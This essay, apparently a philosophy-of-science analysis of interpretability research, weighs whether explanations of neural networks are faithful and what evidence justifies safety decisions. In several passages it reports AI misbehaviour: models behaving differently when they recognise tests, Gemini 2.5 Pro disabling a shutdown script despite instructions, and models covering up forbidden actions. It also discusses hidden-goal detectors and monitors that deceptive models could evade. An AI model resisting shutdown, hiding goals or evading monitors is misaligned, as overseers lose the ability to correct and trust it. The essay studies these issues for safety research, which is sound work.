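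They changed the argument slightly, replacing approximate truth with accuracy in the sense that a map is accurate, because a network contains no sentences that could be true or false. They also considered the objection that training explains AlphaFold's success, so there is no need to appeal to representation. In their view, training explains how the network became successful but not what about the trained network makes its predictions correct, since a copy that appeared on a server by chance, with no training history, would predict just as well.

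They held that the AI argument is as good as the traditional one, so people who accept the traditional argument should accept both. A critic might see this as a reason to reject both. They also noted that the argument shows only that AlphaFold represents its subject accurately, not how it does so.

The claim about representation can be challenged because a representation has to be about something. A crack in a rock might happen to match a coastline so well that sailors could steer by it. Most people would say the crack is not about the coast, since nobody made it or used it to stand for the coast. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that scientific representation should justify inferences from a model to its subject, and that deep networks in general do not meet this requirement.

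In a talk called *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the three philosophers questioned whether their argument was as plausible as the traditional one and proposed a replacement. The new version, in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), concludes only that successful networks contain quasi-representations, which are internal states that would count as representations if they were about something. The crack in the rock would qualify. The paper's example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. On this view, GraphCast's accuracy is evidence that it has internal states that correspond to the weather in the right way, whether or not they are about the weather.

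The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, and interpretability researchers lose little by accepting it. They can look for a variable that rises and falls with wind speed, and test how the network uses it, without settling what it takes for a state to be about the wind.

But even a strong version of the first argument would not establish what form the representation takes. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that a deep network's representation is largely global and does not break down into stable parts that each stand for something. If so, AlphaFold could be an excellent representation of proteins and still contain no separate features to find.

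### Is a successful account of a network faithful?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice. The first time, they argue that networks do so well on new data that their internal computations must roughly match real structure in the world. They conclude that researchers should regard features as real, and that each network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the steps the network actually goes through.

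They then apply the argument to explanations that researchers propose. Such an explanation has to predict the network's activations at each layer. The activations it mentions must also pass three tests for being representations. For a pattern said to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, these would be:

- The pattern occurs when the text is about the bridge.
- Removing the pattern makes the model worse at tasks that involve the bridge.
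- Inserting the pattern into the processing of another text makes the model treat that text as if it were about the bridge.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a successful explanation is probably faithful, because its success would be close to a miracle if it were wrong about how the network works.

The first argument does little to support the second, because a network's success at its task is no evidence that anyone's account of its insides is correct. GraphCast could forecast storms perfectly even if researchers had misidentified every variable inside it. Researchers could also give a correct account of a network that represents nothing true. For example, a network trained on pictures with randomly assigned labels can memorise the labels, and researchers could correctly describe the mechanism that does this, although the network has learned nothing about the world.

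The first argument also doesn't establish that there is only one correct explanation. The XOR network computed its function perfectly, yet two incompatible algorithms fitted it. Even if there is one correct explanation, people might be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they leave the argument for this to later work.

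### What interpretability's record supports

To apply Dawid and Hartmann's version of the argument to interpretability, researchers would need to know how many explanations they had tested, how many had succeeded, and how often wrong explanations succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give examples of success but no success rate.

Their clearest example is Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. According to the account, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. They acknowledge that other explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers replace part of it with the computation the explanation describes. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may provide much too little evidence of faithfulness.

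Selective reporting would make the record look better than it is. Suppose researchers try to explain 40 behaviours of a language model, succeed with eight and publish only those. Readers see eight successes out of eight, but the true rate is 20 per cent. In the table above, a successful explanation at that rate has a 79 per cent chance of being right if wrong explanations succeed 5 per cent of the time, and no chance if they succeed 20 per cent of the time.

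Some evidence suggests that wrong explanations often succeed, at least on easy tests. Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly. If only one of them is the mechanism the network uses, a researcher who picked one at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of picking the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is stricter because it covers the intermediate steps as well as the output. Fewer wrong explanations should pass it, but nobody can use the table without knowing how many fewer.

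Random-weight controls bear on Dieks's objection, because a network with random weights is the closest thing in this field to a universe without molecules. On many of the measures that Heap and colleagues used, a sparse autoencoder was about as likely to score well on a random network as on a trained one. A good score on those measures therefore adds little or nothing to the probability that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. Other measures may distinguish the two kinds of network better, and researchers can check each one in the same way.

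The way researchers choose a circuit can cause the same problem. Suppose they search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a model's answers, then describe one component as finding the name that occurs only once. The circuit will reproduce the answers whether or not that description is correct, because they selected the circuit to do so. The match supports the claim that these components are enough to produce the answers, but not the description of their roles.

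The choice of inputs is another difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a particular range of inputs, so testing an account only on sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop" can at most show that it is faithful for sentences like that. A hundred sentences built on one pattern are also far from a hundred independent tests, because an account that is wrong in general but fits the pattern will pass nearly all of them.

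The clock network avoids the problem of selected inputs because it accepts only 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers, and a computer can run them all. Researchers can also compare its activations with an exact account of the intermediate steps. These checks make it reasonable to believe the main claim, that the network adds by combining angles. A language model has too many possible inputs to run them all, and explanations of its behaviour usually cover a small part of what it does. Researchers may still have good reason to rely on such an explanation for the kind of text they tested it on.

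Researchers could compile the missing record by listing behaviours, picking some at random and reporting every attempt to explain them, including the failures. This would give them R. They could estimate k by writing explanations they know are wrong, for instance by swapping the roles of two components, and measuring the share that pass the same tests. This estimate might be too low, because deliberate errors may be easier to catch than honest mistakes.

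## The case for using a posit without believing it

Nobody has compiled that record yet, and researchers still have to decide what to do with the features and circuits they propose. Accepting or rejecting them are not the only choices. The philosopher Larry Laudan, quoted in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), lists four attitudes that scientists take to theories: accepting, rejecting, pursuing and entertaining them. He thought that neither belief nor disbelief describes how scientists treat the many theories about ideal cases, such as frictionless surfaces.

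### Pursuing and accepting

In 1977 Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means choosing it over its competitors and treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. According to *Scientific Promise* (2026), he observed that scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals. If they didn't, few new theories would be developed, because the old theory usually has more successes when a new one appears.

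Acceptance in Laudan's sense is close to what relying on a claim means here. Lichtenstein (2021) notes in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* that realists and their opponents famously disagree about whether acceptance also involves believing the claim.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that pursuing a theory does not just take less of the same kind of evidence as accepting it. If it did, scientists would always pursue the theories that were already best established. Laudan proposed a test based on the rate of progress, which von Eckardt (1990) criticises in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. On this test, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories are getting better at solving problems faster than any rival's. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems and adds one a year, while a young one has solved six,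 four of them last year. A scientist could sensibly rely on the old tradition and work on the young one. But the test cannot be applied to a tradition that is too new to have a rate of progress.

Superposition was a hypothesis worth pursuing before anyone had good reason to believe it. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) begins its account with neurons that responded to several unrelated things, which researchers did not know how to interpret. Superposition offered a possible explanation. After a 2022 paper studied it in very small networks, researchers began using sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features. By 2025, Sharkey thought this line of work had reached a crisis of its own.

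Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Even if he is right, researchers had good reason to pursue superposition in 2022, because it addressed a real puzzle and led to a method they could test. They had less reason to believe it, though Cammarata says he and much of the field did.

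### Acceptance without belief

Van Fraassen separates accepting a theory from believing it. In his view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody ever observes. It also involves a commitment to work with the theory's concepts. A chemist who accepts atomic theory in this sense talks about atoms and designs experiments around them, but may have no opinion on whether they exist.

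A true theory is always empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory may be false, so

P(true) ≤ P(empirically adequate)

Someone who believes the theory therefore runs an extra risk of being wrong without gaining any extra predictions. The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that a person who uses a theory without reservation to predict, explain and plan already believes it, whatever they call their attitude. This is a good objection to van Fraassen's chemist, but it does not apply to someone who relies on a theory for some purposes and refuses to for others.

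Researchers at Anthropic use one of their own tools in this more limited way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. They train one copy to describe an activation pattern in a few paragraphs of text, and the other to rebuild the pattern from that text alone. They score the result as

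1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

so 0 is no better than guessing the average pattern every time, and 1 is perfect. Their trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the score requires the text to be true.

Some of what the descriptions say is false. When the model is reading about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may mention a king who does not appear in the passage. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. So they read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data,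 in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They could use the descriptions to decide where to look without believing any particular sentence in them.

### Labels and claims of existence

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl pointed out that theoretical terms do two different jobs. An intervening variable is a label that summarises a relation between measurements. A hypothetical construct is a thing or process that the theory says exists. Electrical resistance can serve as a label, defined as

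R = V / I

where V is the voltage across a wire and I the current through it. If the measurements are right, so is the statement that the wire has a resistance of 5 ohms. The claim that electrons are colliding with vibrating atoms in the wire is about a hypothetical construct, and it could be false even if every measurement of resistance were correct.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the difference matters. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's usual tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

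"Test awareness" could be merely a label for how far the activations lie along that direction. On this reading, the finding that lowering the number raises the rate from 0 to 8 per cent is true whatever the direction represents. The term could also name a hypothetical construct, the model's belief that someone is testing it. Only this second reading gives a reason to expect the model's behaviour in ordinary use to be closer to its behaviour after the number was lowered than before. If the direction tracks general caution instead, the researchers have only made the model less cautious, and the 8 per cent is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

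MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that psychologists often introduced a term as a label and ended up treating it as a thing with causal powers. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check a model's underlying beliefs directly. They found that their tool's descriptions mention testing more often when the model reads test transcripts than when it reads real conversations, and less often when they rewrite the tests to be more realistic. They conclude that the tool can identify awareness that the model does not express. But a model that registered test-like wording without concluding anything about its own situation could produce the same pattern.

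### When the cost of error sets the standard

How much evidence someone needs before relying on a claim depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

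Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that the consequences of error matter even earlier, when scientists decide what to record as data. She described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the poison dioxin, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while not counting them could leave people exposed to dioxin. Douglas thinks such consequences can properly affect how much evidence scientists require, but can't take the place of evidence.

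A short calculation gives the standard for taking a precaution. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. C is what the precaution wastes if the danger is not real, and L is the net loss from having skipped the precaution if it is. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and skipping it has an expected loss of pL. The precaution is worth taking when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

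p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Someone can therefore have good reason to act on a claim they think is probably false, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

Declaring a system safe means deciding that the precaution is unnecessary. With the same stakes, that requires the chance of danger to be below 5 per cent, so the system must be more than 95 per cent likely to be safe.

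| Net loss if the precaution was needed (C = 1) | Take the precaution if danger is more probable than | Declare the system safe only if safety is more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 95% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Suppose researchers posit that a certain direction in a model's activations shows whether the model is hiding a goal. If the model scores high and there was no other reason for suspicion, a 5 per cent chance that the posit is right is about enough to justify the precaution. A low score is much less useful. Say there was already a 20 per cent chance of a hidden goal, and the researchers want to know whether a low score allows them to drop the precaution. If the posit is right, there is no hidden goal. If it is wrong, the score is uninformative and the chance stays at 20 per cent. Let r be the probability that the posit is right, and assume that a low score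 is equally likely either way. The remaining chance of a hidden goal is

(1 − r) × 0.20

This falls below 5 per cent only if r is above 75 per cent. If L is 999 instead of 19, r must be above 99.5 per cent.

Lowering the miss rate that researchers will accept from a detector also increases the testing required. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of hidden goals, they would need to try it on 59 models known to have one and get no misses. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they would need 2,995 such models, again with no misses.

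The formula is less helpful when the possible loss, L, is enormous. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million danger justifies the precaution, but nobody can reliably tell such a danger from one that is a thousand times less likely. Some precautions also carry large risks, which C has to include.

### Reasoning about systems that do not exist yet

Many safety claims concern AI systems more capable than any that exist. Scientists normally state a claim and then check it, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Neither method works directly on a future system. Experiments on today's models help only to the extent that future models resemble today's.

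Some alignment researchers borrow methods from theoretical computer science that can show a problem is hard without trying every possible solution. One such method is reduction. If solving problem A would also solve problem B, and B is known to be hard, then A must be hard too. Similar reasoning can be applied to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. For example, a school judged only on exam results may start to neglect everything else. The law is usually stated as if people had a fixed goal that the measure approximates, but their goals change over time. If a changing goal is at least as hard to capture as a fixed one, the difficulty shown for fixed goals also applies to changing ones.

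It is debatable whether a changing goal is harder, since people might adjust their goals to suit what they can measure. But the reduction at least shows which premise a critic has to dispute. Researchers use similar arguments to predict that many different goals would lead an AI system to seek power. Such arguments can show that a danger is probable enough to justify pursuing a claim or taking an easy precaution. They are much weaker grounds for declaring a system safe, because one overlooked possibility can make the declaration false.

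### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Since 2025 several leading interpretability researchers have stopped aiming mainly for complete explanations of neural networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the philosophical case for this shift in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, because it looks for the one true algorithm inside a network. They prefer to treat an explanation as a simplified model, which is useful if it supports prediction and control, still works when researchers intervene on the network, and is robust to noise.

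Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against serious alternatives and to state how uncertain it is, because interpretability methods can find structure even in random networks. Their paper's title refers to a similar false finding, in which a dead fish's brain scan seemed to show responses to photographs of people because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

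Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which it thought was still far out of reach, though it did not rule out that others might succeed. It now judges its methods by their performance on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but learned little about whether their features were the right way to describe a network. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features, being easier to interpret, would work better than other probes on unfamiliar data. This was mostly false, but autoencoders did help the researchers discover things they had not thought to look for.

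Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which took priority, finishing the problems or shutting down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always allowed the shutdown.

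In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, DeepMind's Nanda discussed his move away from hoping for full reverse-engineering. The episode's summary suggests that it would be useful to pick up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose this meant catching 81 per cent of hidden goals, with no false alarms. If the chance of a hidden goal was 20 per cent beforehand, then after the tool finds nothing it is

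(0.20 × 0.19) / (0.20 × 0.19 + 0.80) = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. That is just low enough to drop the precaution when L is 19. To get below the 0.1 per cent needed when L is 999, researchers would need four such tools that miss independently of one another.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Another is that the team has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text,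 although the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

### What happens when conditions change

The main objection to using a posit without believing it is that a false posit may work well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. For example, Petit and Dulong's law of specific heats assumes that all atoms need the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. This is false, but it holds roughly for most solid elements at room temperature. The law overestimates the atomic weight of carbon about fourfold when applied to diamond at room temperature, and it fails for every solid that is cold enough.

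Méloux and colleagues give a general reason to expect such failures in interpretability. When several explanations fit the same data equally well, they can make completely different predictions about new data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a set of simple lies but miss a model that deceives people strategically. This failure would be especially dangerous because people would already trust the detector.

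*The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers in a field that rewards measurable improvement may stop looking for the understanding that would reveal such errors. Its example is Anthropic's system for describing activations in text, which may infer things the activations do not contain. Nobody can trace a claim in a description back to the part of the activation that produced it. A monitor built on these descriptions could therefore report thoughts the model never had.

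Pragmatists can reply that finding a tool's limits doesn't require knowing why it works. In the 1870s the physicist Heinrich Weber heated diamond and found that its specific heat rose towards the value that Petit and Dulong's law predicts. Chemists could then avoid using the law for cold diamond, decades before quantum theory explained the exception. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a detector on unfamiliar kinds of deception and retest it whenever the model changes. DeepMind's team recommends that researchers keep asking how a method could succeed on a proxy task but fail at the real goal.

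A true explanation can also leave out something important. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron that detects pointed objects might also, together with one that represents socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. Researchers who described both neurons correctly would still miss the danger.

The reply works well for a tool used to find leads or raise alarms, since people can follow up and retest what it finds. It works less well for a tool used to declare a system safe in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand. Past performance is not enough there, so the people deciding need a reason to think the tool will keep working, which usually means believing at least part of the explanation behind it.

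## Whether the rival explanations have been ruled out

Believing an explanation requires rejecting its incompatible rivals, but scientists can test only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Even so, some scientists trust a theory partly because nobody has managed to find another that works.

### The no-alternatives argument

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) defends the idea that a failed search for rivals can raise the probability of a theory that nobody has tested. A search is more likely to fail when there are few rivals to find, so its failure is evidence that there are few. If there are few, the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be right. This support is indirect, because a theory does not predict the failure of the search. Atomic theory, for example, does not predict what chemists will fail to think of.

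Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a theory has no rivals, in which case it is right. Otherwise it has three equally good rivals, and one chance in four of being right. Before anyone searches, its probability is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475

Let m be the chance that a search would miss the rivals if they exist. Once a search has found nothing, the probability becomes

(0.3 + 0.7 × m × 0.25) / (0.3 + 0.7 × m)

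If m is 40 per cent, the theory's probability rises from about 0.48 to 0.64. If m is 90 per cent, it rises only to 0.49. If nobody looks, m is 100 per cent and the probability doesn't change.

Dawid and colleagues point out that a search may also fail because the problem is too hard for present-day science. Suppose scientists think it equally likely that they face an easier problem, with m at 40 per cent, or a harder one, with m at 90 per cent. A failed search raises the probability of the theory from 0.48 to 0.55, but it raises the probability that the problem is the harder one by more, from 0.50 to 0.62.

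The result also depends on the starting figures. If the chance that there are no rivals is 1 per cent instead of 30, a search with m at 40 per cent raises the theory's probability only from 0.26 to 0.27. Tushar Menon claimed that the argument matters only if the starting figures are implausible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that suitable figures are plausible in a successful research field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept this kind of evidence.

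Dawid and colleagues use "right" to mean empirically adequate, in roughly van Fraassen's sense, rather than true. They count two theories as one if they make the same predictions, because otherwise anyone could invent endless rivals by adding details that don't change the predictions.

### The dispute over string theory

Dawid developed the argument to explain why many physicists trust string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and is meant to cover gravity together with the other forces. Its characteristic effects lie many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of experiments. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) lists the three arguments in his 2013 book:

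- Nobody has found a viable alternative that covers all the fundamental forces.
- The theory unexpectedly explained things it was not designed for, such as the entropy of black holes.
- Earlier theories that physicists accepted for lack of alternatives went on to pass experimental tests.

The third argument gives a reason to think that m is low in physics. But according to the same paper, general relativity is an awkward example of such a theory, because Einstein checked his work against the motion of Mercury as he developed it, and alternatives were in circulation at the time.

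The physicist Carlo Rovelli is a founder of loop quantum gravity, which competes with string theory to describe gravity at the smallest scales. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) replies that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. String theorists say this of their theory, and supporters of loop quantum gravity say it of theirs, starting from different assumptions. He adds that experiments did not find several things string theorists predicted, including a negative cosmological constant and new particles at the energies that CERN's collider could reach. By Dawid's probabilistic reasoning, each failure should lower confidence in string theory, yet the string theorist Joe Polchinski put its probability at 98.5 per cent.

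Rovelli also complains about the word "confirm". Philosophers who work with probabilities use it for any evidence that makes a theory more probable, even if the probability only rises from 0.48 to 0.49, while most people, including scientists, use it for evidence strong enough to rely on. Rovelli accepts that physicists need arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but he thinks only experiments can make a theory reliable.

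Dawid and colleagues have a better example in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s, physicists were confident that some version of it was correct, because they knew of no other way to account for the data within their theory. They did not particularly trust any one version. Experimenters at CERN found a Higgs particle in 2012. A lack of known alternatives supports a broad claim more easily, because many apparent rivals are versions of it.

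*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists seldom say a theory has no alternatives, only that it is the best available. The paper recommends developing rivals on purpose, which would also lower m.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that a thousand hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" may fit the facts equally well. Duhem similarly argued that experiments showing light is not a stream of particles would prove that it is a wave only if nothing else were possible.

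The philosopher Kyle Stanford supports this worry with the history of science. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and to today's. Each time, he argues, the evidence that supported the old theory also supported its successor, which nobody had yet imagined. Since this has happened repeatedly, he concludes that the evidence for today's theories probably also supports rivals that nobody has imagined. His argument only needs these rivals to fit the evidence collected so far, not to agree with the current theory on every possible observation.

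Philip Kitcher answers such doubts by saying that critics should produce a rival, and scientists will then consider whether it is serious. This is reasonable when the doubt is a bare possibility, but Stanford offers a track record. Stanford and Dawid both use the history of science to estimate m in the earlier calculation, and Stanford's estimate is much higher. As with the base-rate problem, neither has a count of cases that would settle the value of m.

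Atomism is an obvious test of whether scientists can rule out rival explanations nobody has imagined. Sherri Roush suggested that they had done so through ingenuity, but Stanford (2009) denies this in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*. The catch-all hypothesis is that a theory is false for some reason, known or unknown. To test a theory against it, a scientist has to say how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false, which depends partly on theories nobody has imagined. The calculation based on Achinstein's account of Perrin used an invented figure of 0.01 for this probability. Stanford argues that scientists cannot generally list and test every possibility when they theorise about what the world is fundamentally made of.

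He later published *"Atoms Exist" Is Probably True* (2015). He does not expect scientists to give up the sentence "atoms exist", but he thinks the question is whether their theories will keep changing as deeply and unpredictably as before. The history of atoms partly supports him, since physicists kept the word but replaced hard, elastic balls with quantum objects that nobody in 1860 had conceived of. But the narrower claim that matter comes in countable units survived this change.

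Researchers who study small neural networks can get a better idea of how often scientists miss a rival explanation than the history of physics allows, because several teams can analyze the same network, while nobody can rerun history.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues gave what is probably the best-known explanation of a complete network. Their one-layer network learned modular addition, which in this case is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network first memorised its examples, answering those perfectly and new ones badly, and later learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues say this method has three steps.

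1. The network places each number on a circle. With p numbers, a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number.
2. It combines two points by multiplying their coordinates, which adds their angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

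On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. With 59 numbers and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.994. With k = 17, the neighbour's score falls to −0.24, but an answer that is 7 too high scores 0.994. That answer scores only 0.73 on the first circle, so adding the scores from the two circles separates the correct answer from both wrong ones. The networks use several circles for this reason.

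Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described another, which they called the Pizza. It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. These pairs all add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 and 2 | 15° | 0.71 |
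| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |

The directions 15° and 195° are the two halves of one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. Opposite numbers cause trouble, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The score therefore shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle:

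|cos (w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative totals with zero.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained on 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network vary how much information it moves from each position in the input, and the other had attention fixed at a constant level. In the constant-attention network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, and it did so much less in the ordinary one. They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75. A researcher who knew only of the Clock could have considered 75 per cent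 a fairly good fit.

Both methods give the right answer, so checking more answers could not have revealed the difference between them. Zhong and colleagues had to look at the network's intermediate steps and its confidence.

### One algorithm after all?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that ordinary attention tends to produce the Clock and constant attention the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped neurons by the circle they used and studied each group as a whole, in hundreds of newly trained networks and in the two that Zhong and colleagues published as examples. In both published networks, the totals inside the neurons formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza requires.

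Their explanation is that each neuron in the first layer adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b. If both waves have the same shift φ, the total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor on the right is the Pizza's dependence on distance. If the shifts are unrelated, the group forms a doughnut-shaped surface instead, and the team found this surface in networks that receive the two numbers side by side. The Clock's pattern appears in neither case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also regard the disc as a flattened doughnut, and so see all these networks as using versions of one solution. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers also proposed a single algorithm for all of them, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number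 from its remainders after several divisions.

The two networks published in 2023 still differed in how much their outputs depended on distance, so "the same algorithm" has to allow for differences of that size. The field also hasn't settled on the new view. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions, and says they give interpretability researchers a ground truth to compare their results with.

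The accounts agree that the networks turn numbers into waves of a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats this as established and examines how a trained network uses the waves to add. The broad claim is reasonable to believe because it has held up each time the details were revised. The narrower claim that networks add angles by multiplying coordinates now has a serious rival explanation, even for the kind of network in which Nanda and colleagues found it.

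Modular multiplication shows how researchers can miss a pattern because of the way they order the numbers. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers found that networks trained on this task used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. But if you write each number as a power of the same base, you can multiply the numbers by adding their exponents. In arithmetic with remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses a trained network using waves in these exponents instead of in the original numbers.

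### Rearranging five objects

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. This extends the idea of adding angles, since a matrix can describe a rotation. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a process closer to elimination. In their account, one neuron might respond to whether object 2 ends up in fourth place. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. If not, the neuron can become active and make the network more likely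 to choose answers that put object 2 elsewhere. Mathematicians use the term "cosets" for the sets of rearrangements that such neurons pick out.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but not explained how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account allows many settings of the weights, some of which would perform badly.

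Wu and colleagues propose that the network represents a rearrangement by how it moves a set of points. For four objects, these are the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The first team saw matrices because a matrix moves the points, and the second team saw cosets because all rearrangements that move a point to the same place affect a neuron equally.

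This account also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one of the available sets of matrices far more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The common set can work with 5 points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues did not stop at arguing that their account was more complete. They turned explanations into computer programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network, in four steps:

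1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
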